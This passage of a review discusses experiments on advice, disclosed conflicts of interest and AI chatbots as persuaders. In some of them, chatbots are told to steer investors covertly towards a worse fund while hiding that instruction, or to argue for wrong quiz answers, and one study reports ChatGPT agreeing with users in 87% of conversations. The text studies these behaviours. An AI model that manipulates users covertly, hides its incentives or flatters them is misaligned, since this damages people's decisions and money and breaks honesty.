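Raters may also reward agreement. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. ChatGPT affirmed what the advisee was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Advisees who found their adviser more agreeable, whether human or chatbot, also found them less manipulative. Training chatbots on such reactions would likely make them even more agreeable.

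Agreement of this kind makes an adviser's confidence less informative. If the saver mentions that she is leaning towards the second product, a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may reply that it is certainly the better one. If she had been leaning towards the first, it would have praised that one instead. The word "certainly" then depends on what she said and not on which product is better. She can guard against this by not revealing her preference, or by asking again in a new conversation and saying she prefers the other product.

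### Film questions that a chatbot got wrong

A chatbot that always answers can also affect whether people admit that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash.

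The researchers had picked details that people rarely write about online, because a model trained mostly on text would probably get them wrong. Step 3.5 Flash nearly always did. Monica drives a Toyota in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but when asked about her car, the model named a 2007 Fiat 500 and explained how it suited her character.

In Study 1a, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with it 6%. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced it with answers it had given earlier. People then declined 44% of the time without those answers and 3% with them.

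The other three studies also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 3, a reminder of these payments appeared with every question. Study 4 kept the reminder but showed the chatbot's answer automatically.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know": without chatbot, with chatbot | Right answers: without chatbot, with chatbot |
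|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3 | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4 | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

People with the chatbot attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given the chatbot's wrong answer where they would have been right on their own. The scoring may have made this effect larger. For the question about Monica's vehicle, the researchers accepted "a car" as correct, so a participant who had a vague but acceptable answer in mind lost the point by copying the chatbot's more precise one.

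Paying people for accuracy made them somewhat more careful. In Study 3 they consulted the chatbot on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when they weren't paid, and they were right more often. They also said "I don't know" a little more often, though still far less than people without the chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when a chatbot was available, but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies.

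The advice lost money for the participants who were paid. Going by the averages in Study 3, a participant with the chatbot lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for one without it. A participant who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. But the confidence ratings, which they collected only in Study 2, allow the simpler explanation that people answered more often because the chatbot made them more confident. Average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 for people without the chatbot and 75.9 for people with it. With payment, it was 37.7 and 73.5. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, it makes sense for people to answer if they are more than 50% sure. Participants who believed the chatbot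 were therefore right to answer given how sure they were, but they were too sure. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate greater trust in the AI system from a lower threshold for answering.

It is hard to say whether even that confidence was unreasonable. Participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong, and they may have had good experiences with chatbots on similar topics. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but often answered the others correctly. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots affect people's accuracy in general. But the experiments show that people can become very sure of an answer they can't check, and that a payment of 10 cents doesn't prevent this. Nobody has yet tested whether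 "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually right.

People took this advice much more readily than they usually take advice from others, but so did the students who guessed weights from photographs when nobody told them the results. Both groups had little idea of the answer and some reason to think the adviser knew more.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern in questions that people could have worked out for themselves. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

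Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI system's answers were right. According to a summary by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted the system when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's output with little scrutiny. The term fits these puzzles better than the film questions, because people could have found the error in the puzzles with a little arithmetic.

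### Trusted advice that changed little

People can also think highly of a chatbot's advice without acting on it. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Participants who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than those who talked to a person did. ChatGPT also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation compared with 65 for the human advisers.

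Yet the differences in donations were not statistically significant. People gave an average of £25.80 after a conversation with ChatGPT, £28.30 after one with a person and £30.40 without advice. ChatGPT may still have made people noticeably less generous, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its advice and no advice runs from about £10 less to about £1 more.

ChatGPT's agreeableness may explain why it changed so little. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the donations it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. They think it adapted to what each user already wanted. Asking the model only for its own choice would have given a misleading picture of its advice.

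The donation decision, unlike a film question, also had no right answer for the adviser to know. Participants had stated a preference before the conversation, and that preference strongly predicted what they finally gave. The saver is in a weaker position because she wants whichever product will earn more and doesn't know which that is. Her adviser may also have a stake in her choice, whereas neither ChatGPT nor the human advisers had anything to gain from the size of the donation.

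## Disclosed conflicts of interest in experiments with coin jars and house prices

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest in finance and medicine is to disclose it, so that the advisee can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can backfire. Their advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed, and the advisees didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

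The 147 participants, all students, guessed the value of the coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Advisees read one adviser's suggested value, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate. Some advisers also earned more when the advisee's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high, up to $5.50 if it exceeded the true value by more than $5. Advisees read about this conflict in a line of bold type in one version of the experiment and did not know about it in another.

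The averages below come from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, except for the fourth row, which is the advisers' advice minus their private estimates. Advisers gave these estimates separately from their advice and earned a bonus if the estimates were accurate. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
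| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advisee's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Amount taken off the advice | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |
| Advisee's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Advisee's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average advice by $4.00. Advisees discounted the advice by only $2.67 more, so their estimates rose by $1.33. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the increases in discounting and in the estimates could be due to chance.

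Oddly, the advisees who knew about the conflict were almost exactly right on average ($18.14 against $18.16), yet they made the largest individual errors. Their estimates were more scattered, probably because their advisers differed so much in how far they exaggerated. The warning told an advisee which way the advice was likely to lean but not by how much. (Cain left out two pieces of advice from one adviser with a disclosed conflict, who valued one jar at a cent and another at $4,000.)

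The average was also correct partly by accident. People tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice, and advisees who sensibly discounted it could end up less accurate. Cain therefore recalculated the errors as if each jar had held what advisers with aligned pay privately thought it held. This gave average errors of $3.41 with aligned pay, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one. Disclosure looks even worse by this measure, but the measure compares people's estimates with values the jars didn't have.

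### House prices

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) describes a second experiment, designed to avoid this problem, in which 261 people estimated what four houses in Pittsburgh had sold for. Advisees had a photograph, a map and basic facts such as the number of bedrooms. Advisers also had the tax valuation and the sale prices of comparable houses. Each advisee kept the same adviser throughout, and before the third and fourth houses everyone learned the true price of the previous one. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote it out by hand under their advice.

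| | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $202,978 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Advice | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Amount taken off the advice | $614 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Advisee's estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Advisee's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

(The column for aligned pay shows the version without disclosure. Disclosing aligned pay made no significant difference.)

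Disclosure raised advisers' suggested prices by about $19,300 and the amount advisees subtracted from them by about $14,400. Advisees' estimates rose by about $8,400, more than the $4,900 difference between those figures, partly because some averages counted advisers with two advisees twice and others counted them once.

The houses had sold for about $190,400 on average, so in the second study, unlike the first, discounting inflated advice brought people closer to the truth. The increase in discounting was also statistically significant this time. Advisees still earned significantly less when they knew about the conflict, although the rise in their estimates could be due to chance. Feedback made no detectable difference, but people received it only twice, which may not have been enough to learn from. Neither experiment included a group without advice, so it isn't clear whether advisees would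 have done better to ignore a conflicted adviser.

### Why advisers exaggerate and advisees follow

One explanation for the advisers' behaviour is strategic exaggeration. An adviser who expects the advisee to subtract $5 adds another $5 to compensate, much as the chatbot in the savings example added 24 points once the saver began subtracting 12. Another explanation is moral licensing, in which an adviser who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone may feel free to do it once that person has been warned.

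*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) acknowledges a logical problem with strategic exaggeration, since a selfish adviser who could earn more by exaggerating more would have no reason to wait for disclosure. It also summarises two follow-up experiments. In one, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected advisees to reject anything too blatant. In the other, people judged it less unethical to mislead an advisee who had received a disclosure. The paper calls this strong evidence for moral licensing, though the experiment tested what people condone, not what they do when money is at stake.

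The advisees' mistake may come from anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just considered. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States, after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low, and others learned that it was random. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

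Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the replication as successful because advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure. But Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made advisees' estimates higher or less accurate, or made advisees discount the advice more. Disclosure left advisees financially worse off only when she combined her data with the original data. The evidence that disclosure increases advisers' exaggeration is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms advisees.

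The effect of disclosure on advisers depends on who they are. When ordinary participants play the adviser, disclosure tends to increase bias in financial advice, where they regard self-interest as normal, and to reduce it in medical advice, where they think the patient should come first. Professional financial and medical advisers typically give less biased advice when they have to disclose a conflict, but they have professional norms to live up to that students playing estate agents in an experiment do not.

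### Fines and reputations

Advisers in these experiments also had nothing to lose by exaggerating. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, changed that with 202 students, half of them investors and half advisers. Each investor had 100 points, worth $10, and could put any number of them into a risky asset. The investment doubled if the investor guessed a hidden number to within ten, and otherwise lost half its value. The adviser knew the number was between 26 and 50, so an honest adviser would have suggested 38. But the adviser earned more the higher the investor guessed, as long as the investor put something into the asset.

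In some sessions, investors could also commit to punishing bad advice. If an investor did so and then lost money, the investor paid ten points, and the adviser lost 25 points if the suggestion was more than ten away from the true value.

| | Advice: average distance from 38 | Investor's average error | Investor's earnings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden conflict, no fines | 20 | 22 | 93 |
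| Hidden conflict, fines possible | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Disclosed conflict, no fines | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosed conflict, fines possible | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Disclosure alone did not make the advice more biased here, perhaps because a suspicious investor could decline to invest. Without fines, 22% of investors who knew about the conflict put nothing into the asset, while everyone who didn't know invested. Advice was best when investors knew about the conflict and could also fine the adviser. The threat of a fine seems to have mattered more than the fines themselves, since only 15% of those investors imposed one, which puts the average fine at less than four points.

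Church and Kuang compared this group with the other three combined. The difference between disclosure with fines and disclosure without them is less certain, because the spread of the results suggests that a five-point gap in the advice could easily arise by chance.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who has come to believe in a sponsor's drug isn't lying, so a patient who looks for signs of dishonesty won't find any. The coin-jar advisers with a conflict may also have come to believe their own advice. They privately valued the jars about a dollar higher than the other advisers did, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

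Reputation can also restrain advisers, but it may not work well alongside disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021), advisers estimated the value of two coin jars from photographs. They earned 75 cents each time an advisee chose them over a rival, and another 50 cents if the advisee then picked jar A. Advisees rated their advisers from one to five stars, and later advisees could see the average.

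When the conflict of interest was hidden, advisers valued jar A 11 cents lower if it earned them a bonus than if it didn't, a difference consistent with chance. When the conflict was disclosed, they valued the jar 52 cents higher with the bonus than without it. Given the same estimates, advisees who knew about the bonus were also about ten percentage points more likely to choose jar A, and may have wanted to do the adviser a favour.

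This is weaker evidence against disclosure than it first appears. There were only 36 advisers, and the standard errors imply that a difference this large between the two versions would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. The 52-cent exaggeration is also much smaller than the $7 that advisers with a disclosed conflict added in the original coin-jar study, so reputation may still have restrained the advisers in this experiment.

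### When people discount sensibly

Advisees in the coin-jar and house-price experiments had to work out how many dollars to subtract from the adviser's estimate. People seem more capable when they only have to judge whether a bonus makes advice more or less believable. In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) modeled how a rational listener should make this judgment. In their model, the adviser gives the listener's interests a weight λ, between 0 and 1, and the adviser's own interests the remaining 1 − λ.

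Suppose the second savings product is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse for the saver than the first, and whoever recommends it earns a bonus worth *s* units. To that person, the value of her choosing it is

*v* = λ × (+1 or −1) + (1 − λ) × *s*

Suppose also that they recommend it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4*v*)), so that they usually, but not always, recommend what they prefer. If an acquaintance with λ = 0.5 recommends the product and earns no bonus, the saver should be 88% sure it is better for her. With a bonus of one unit, she should be only 66% sure, because the bonus is another reason for the acquaintance to recommend it. For a close friend with λ = 0.9, the same bonus lowers the figure only from 97% to 96%.

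A longer version of this work, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), compared the model with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 626 Americans read about recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine. The credit card recommendation came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted the recommendation less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the person cared about them. Average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. A simpler rule that subtracted the size of the bonus from the adviser's perceived goodwill fitted the ratings about as well.

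The second experiment, with 555 people, tested the model against the cruder rule by tying the adviser's bonus to a benefit for the advisee. For example, the adviser and advisee split the credit card bonus equally. Larger bonuses made people trust the recommendation more, which the model predicts and the cruder rule does not.

Each participant rated imaginary advice and saw all the bonuses side by side, which made the bonuses hard to overlook. Participants in the second experiment were also told why the adviser's gain was good for the advisee, and 83 people who didn't understand this were excluded. The results therefore show that people can reason well about a motive once someone points it out.

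People may not take others' incentives into account unprompted. In the experiments in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), some participants had stronger incentives to be accurate than others, which affected their accuracy. But among the people who had to predict or use their answers, few consistently understood even whether stronger incentives made the answers more or less accurate. There is some evidence, though, that people are vigilant with real partners. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of people answer the same questions one after the other, and found that competition between them encouraged dishonest advice and also reduced its influence.

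Outside the laboratory, *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) tested letters that told patients about their doctors' financial ties to industry. The letters informed patients, but the researchers concluded that disclosure is not a complete solution if the aim is for patients to consider possible bias when making decisions.

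### The fear of giving offence

Disclosure can also make people follow advice even though they trust it less. If a doctor has just mentioned a referral fee, declining to join a drug trial can sound like an accusation, even when the patient simply dislikes risk. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) is named for the fear that rejecting advice will signal distrust.

An experiment on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects whether people follow advice. A man in business clothes paid 253 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey, then let them exchange the money for a lottery ticket that paid between $0 and $10, with an average of $4.72. Without any advice, 8% took the ticket. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% did. When he recommended it and mentioned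 that the lottery was risky instead of mentioning his bonus, 17% took it, so the extra conversation doesn't explain the increase.

Passengers who heard about the bonus trusted the advice less and reported more insinuation anxiety. But one of the two questions measuring this anxiety asked whether they felt uncomfortable because they suspected bias, which isn't quite a fear of giving offence. Some passengers may just have wanted to help the man earn his bonus.

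That second motive probably played a larger part in an earlier experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe. Participants chose between two dice, one with prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers gained only if the participant picked the worse die. Among participants who were advised to pick it, 52% complied when they didn't know about the conflict of interest and 81% when they did. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, attributes such results to people feeling obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests.

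People feel less pressure to follow advice when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict. In another experiment in *Insinuation Anxiety*, 785 people imagined a doctor recommending a procedure that would earn the doctor money. Without disclosure, they rated their willingness to follow the advice at 3.73 out of 5. It fell to 3.14 if the doctor disclosed the payment and to 2.89 if a receptionist handed them a sheet about it. Even the doctor's own disclosure reduced compliance in this imagined setting, perhaps because it is easier to turn down a recording than someone in person. In the dice experiments, people also complied less if they could choose in private or had time to think.

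### What carries over to an AI adviser

A chatbot user normally has privacy and time, and there is nobody in the room to offend. A company notice next to the chatbot's reply is more like the receptionist's sheet than the doctor's own disclosure. Some people are polite to chatbots, so a reply such as "I earn a commission if you choose this" might still create a little pressure, but there is no good reason to expect an effect as large as the one in the ferry experiment.

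Moral licensing requires a conscience, which the people who write a chatbot's instructions have even if the chatbot doesn't. They may feel freer to have it push a product once they have disclosed the commission in the small print. Strategic exaggeration can happen without a conscience or even a plan, because if disclosure hurts sales, an operator that tests different wordings may well settle on a more emphatic pitch. Fines could discourage this, provided they fall on the operator.

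Anchoring doesn't depend on who gives the advice. A saver who reads that the second product will earn her £2,000 has that number in mind whether it came from a person or a program. If she also reads that the operator earns a commission, she still doesn't know how much to subtract from the estimate. Experiments with chatbots that promote a bank's funds or sponsored books test how much such notices help.

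People must suspect that a chatbot serves someone else's interests before they can discount its advice for that reason. Some evidence suggests that people are wary of machines. According to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), people who knew that an AI system was involved in an economic game trusted less and earned less. When people weren't sure whether one was involved, they behaved as they would with another person. Yet when they could hand their own decisions to the system, they did so about 40% of the time.

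Someone may cooperate less with a machine in such games because they expect it to cheat, or because they don't mind cheating it, so less trust doesn't prove that people think machines are selfish. And in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than human advisers.

People also tend to associate an algorithm with the one purpose it was built for. When observers learn that someone took advice from an algorithm, they explain that person's later behaviour mainly by the algorithm's primary goal. They consider other goals more readily when the same advice comes from a human. If users think about their own adviser this way, they may assume a savings chatbot is there to find them good savings products and overlook that it may also be there to sell those products. A disclosure could then tell them something they hadn't considered, whereas most people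 already suspect that a car salesman is on commission.

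## A bank's chatbot that promotes the worse fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that investors followed a bank's chatbot about as readily as one with no declared interest, even when the bank's chatbot promoted a fund that was certain to pay them less. People who assume that a savings chatbot is there only to help them should become more careful when they learn that a bank profits from their choice, but the study found no sign of this.

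The researchers ran the experiment online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 people. Of these, 2,300 were investors who chose between two funds, and the others played banks or human advisers. A random draw decided which fund each adviser or chatbot had to promote.

### Two fees and one better fund

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25p, in each of six periods. They first decided how many units, from 15 to 100, to put into an index fund every period. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30%, and otherwise fell by 10%.

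Investors then chose between two funds that tracked this index. Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from every payment and 3% of the final value. Someone who pays in *x* units a period ends up with

(*x* − fixed fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth

where growth is what one unit invested in each period would be worth at the end without fees. It is the same for both funds, so the fund with the larger product of the first two terms pays more whatever the index does.

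For a payment of 50 units, that product is 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 for Fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 for Fund B. Because A pays more whatever the index does, no attitude to risk could justify choosing B. If the index falls in all six periods, A pays 184 units and B pays 180. If it rises in all six, A pays 724 and B pays 708.

For a payment of 100 units the order is reversed, with 89.18 for A and 91.18 for B. The two are equal at about 66.7 units, so A is better for payments up to 66 and B from 67. (With these fees there is a quicker check, which is to turn the fixed fee into a percentage of the payment and add the other fee. At 50 units this gives 4% + 9% = 13% for A and 12% + 3% = 15% for B.)

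However, an investor who paid in 50 units a period lost only about 3p on average by choosing the worse fund, and the average loss never exceeded 9p, whatever the amount paid in. A saver who stood to lose the same proportion of £10,000, about £230, might look at the fees more carefully.

### What investors chose

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and had information on both the investor's payment and the fees. When the researchers simply asked the model which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 trials. For the experiment, they told it to steer investors subtly towards its assigned fund and never to reveal the assignment. They suggested no persuasion tactics and limited its answers to three short sentences.

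Some investors talked to a chatbot presented neutrally, and others to one described as their bank's. A third group exchanged messages with another participant. That participant, like the one playing the bank, earned £2.50 if the investor chose the assigned fund. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Better fund promoted | Worse fund promoted | Average of the two |
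|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 63.7% |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 62.6% |
| Paid lay adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% | 64.5% |

Every kind of advice strongly affected what people chose, but the average quality of their decisions stayed close to the result without advice, and the differences could be due to chance. The draw favoured the better fund about half the time, so the good and bad advice roughly cancelled out. Someone who looked only at these averages would have concluded that the chatbot made no difference.

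A real bank wouldn't pick the fund to promote at random. Going by these figures, its customers would be better off without the chatbot if it promoted the worse fund more than 48% of the time. If it did so 80% of the time, only 46% of customers would choose the better fund. Greubel and colleagues cite research by Anagol and colleagues (2017), which found that Indian life-insurance agents working on commission recommended strictly worse products.

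### What the disclosure left out

Investors read in their instructions that the participant playing their bank would receive a bonus, "the size of which depends on your choice of fund provider", but not which fund paid the bank more. Investors who asked the chatbot learned no more, because it was instructed to reply that it had no information about the bonus's exact amount or structure.

A careful investor could still have inferred that a chatbot working for the bank would recommend the fund that paid the bank. But she couldn't correct for this by subtracting an amount, as people tried to do with inflated house prices, because she had to pick one of the two funds. If the chatbot would have praised the same fund whatever its merits, she should have ignored the recommendation and relied on her own comparison of the fees.

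Nobody had told the investors that the chatbot was biased, though, so they also had to consider that it might be honest. Suppose an honest chatbot is right 99% of the time, as GPT-5 mini was, and a conflicted one 50% of the time. If the chance that it is conflicted is *q*, its recommendation is right with probability

0.99 − 0.49 × *q*

An investor whose own judgement is right 63.7% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, should follow the chatbot's advice when they disagree unless she thinks *q* is above 72%. Many investors could therefore have read the disclosure, taken it seriously and still had good reason to follow the advice.

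The notice would have been more useful if it had named the fund that paid the bank, or if that fund had carried a "sponsored" label. A recommendation of the other fund would then have been good evidence, because it would have lost the bank money. The Indiana students who knew which project earned the consultant a double commission accepted advice for the other project much more often than advice for that one.

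Some investors may also have overlooked the disclosure, which was in the instructions they read at the start. The comprehension questions covered only how often they would allocate their money and how much they had. Others may have wanted the person playing the bank to get the bonus, just as some ferry passengers may have wanted to help the man with the lottery tickets.

The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the disclosure either. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosing the bank's interest could have raised the share of investors choosing the better one by up to nine percentage points, within the margin of error. Some evidence suggests that people react to a blunter warning. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended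 by AI, relative to products recommended by humans.

Investors could protect themselves better by asking the chatbot to calculate how much of their payment would be left after each fund's fees than by being suspicious of it. Its instructions allowed simple calculations on request. Without this comparison, the chatbot could make a true but one-sided case for either fund, because each was cheaper than the other on one fee.

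### Investors who chose well without advice

Fund B was better for investors who paid in at least 67 units, and 87.7% of them chose it when they had no advice. Only about 48% chose Fund B when a chatbot promoted Fund A, whether or not the chatbot was the bank's. When a human adviser promoted Fund A, 70.5% still chose Fund B. Greubel and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that financial literacy alone can protect people from biased AI advice.

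But these investors may not have understood the fees as well as the 87.7% suggests. Fund A was better for those who paid in less, yet only 28.1% of them chose it unaided, so most people in both groups chose B. Many probably just looked for the lower percentage fee, which Greubel and colleagues also mention as a possible explanation. Doing so led to the better fund only when payments were large.

Someone who has picked the right fund by a rule of thumb can't explain why it is still the better choice when a chatbot points out that the other fund has a lower fixed fee. The investors who paid in more tended to score higher on financial literacy, but the experiment doesn't show how often a chatbot can mislead someone who has done the arithmetic.

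The investors with small payments had the most to gain from good advice. When the chatbot promoted Fund A to them, the share choosing it rose from 28.1% to 74.4% with the neutral version and to 85.6% with the bank's.

### Why the chatbot outdid human advisers

Investors were more likely to choose the promoted fund when the bank's chatbot advised them than when a lay adviser did, by about 10 percentage points if that fund was the better one and about 14 points if it was the worse one. Greubel and colleagues also tested 200 advisers who had told the recruitment platform that they worked in financial advice. Of the investors they advised, 82.2% chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it, and 38.4% chose it when the adviser promoted the worse fund.

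The figures for the two chatbots combined were 88.6% and 34.8%. Because there were so few professionals, the difference between them and the chatbots on the first figure is only weak evidence of a real advantage, and the difference on the second could easily be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot would beat a good financial adviser.

It isn't clear from the conversations why the chatbot was more persuasive than the lay advisers. Most investors sent a single message, whether to a chatbot or a person. Chatbots used the fees as an argument more often (in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for human advisers) and wrote longer, more analytical replies. Human advisers scored higher on a measure of confident language. None of these differences accounted for the gap in persuasion.

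Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser was, from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was human. Chatbots averaged 6.2 and people 4.7. Among the conversations in this analysis, the 12-point gap in success shrank to 2 points after the researchers adjusted for these ratings. When they also adjusted for the style of the language, the gap was 6 points.

The model rated advice it had written itself, although a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. A larger problem is that the persuasiveness ratings don't measure what made the advice persuasive. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a machine, so some may have followed the chatbot because they expected it to be better with numbers. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations.

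Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did in conversations about British politics, even after the debaters had practised against the AI system and studied its replies. They traced this advantage to the length and speed of the AI systems' messages. The debaters typically wrote about 54 words per message and the AI systems 294. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

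Information may matter less when people choose between funds, since that choice depends on only five numbers. The chatbot had to be brief, and the length of its advice didn't explain its success.

The goal an AI system is given may matter too. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems told to raise money for Save the Children were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers. The chatbot in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues was meant to advise people, not to raise money, and it didn't increase how much they gave.

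### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

The same model can make people more or less accurate depending on which answer it has to argue for. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some took it alone, while others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person. The persuader had to argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had been assigned to argue for.

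| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

As with the funds, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the AI system caused more of both than the human persuaders. Claude talked people into the wrong answer 46% of the time, compared with 35% for humans. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI system and might or might not be helpful, so an AI label can't explain Claude's advantage, although some people may have guessed what they were talking to.

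In a second study, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 18 when it argued for wrong ones. Developers have since replaced both models with more capable ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest that extremely confident wording may partly explain Claude's success. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" more often than human persuaders did, and people were more likely to agree with persuaders who used them. But DeepSeek used these words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. The human fund advisers also had higher confidence scores than the AI systems. Both findings make it doubtful that sounding sure was the main reason for the AI systems' advantage.

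Claude's influence also faded. On the first question, people went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human, but this lead shrank by about one point per question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they went along with it 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise.

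They may have learned to distrust it, or the people who resisted may have known more to begin with. Investors chose a fund only once, so they had no chance to learn distrust from earlier choices.

### Hidden goals in shopping advice

The fund chatbot and the quiz persuaders swayed people without a list of psychological tricks. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a list would make a difference. The 233 participants imagined either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. In each case, they had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful fitness tracker might cost more than the buyer's budget or need a subscription for its main features.

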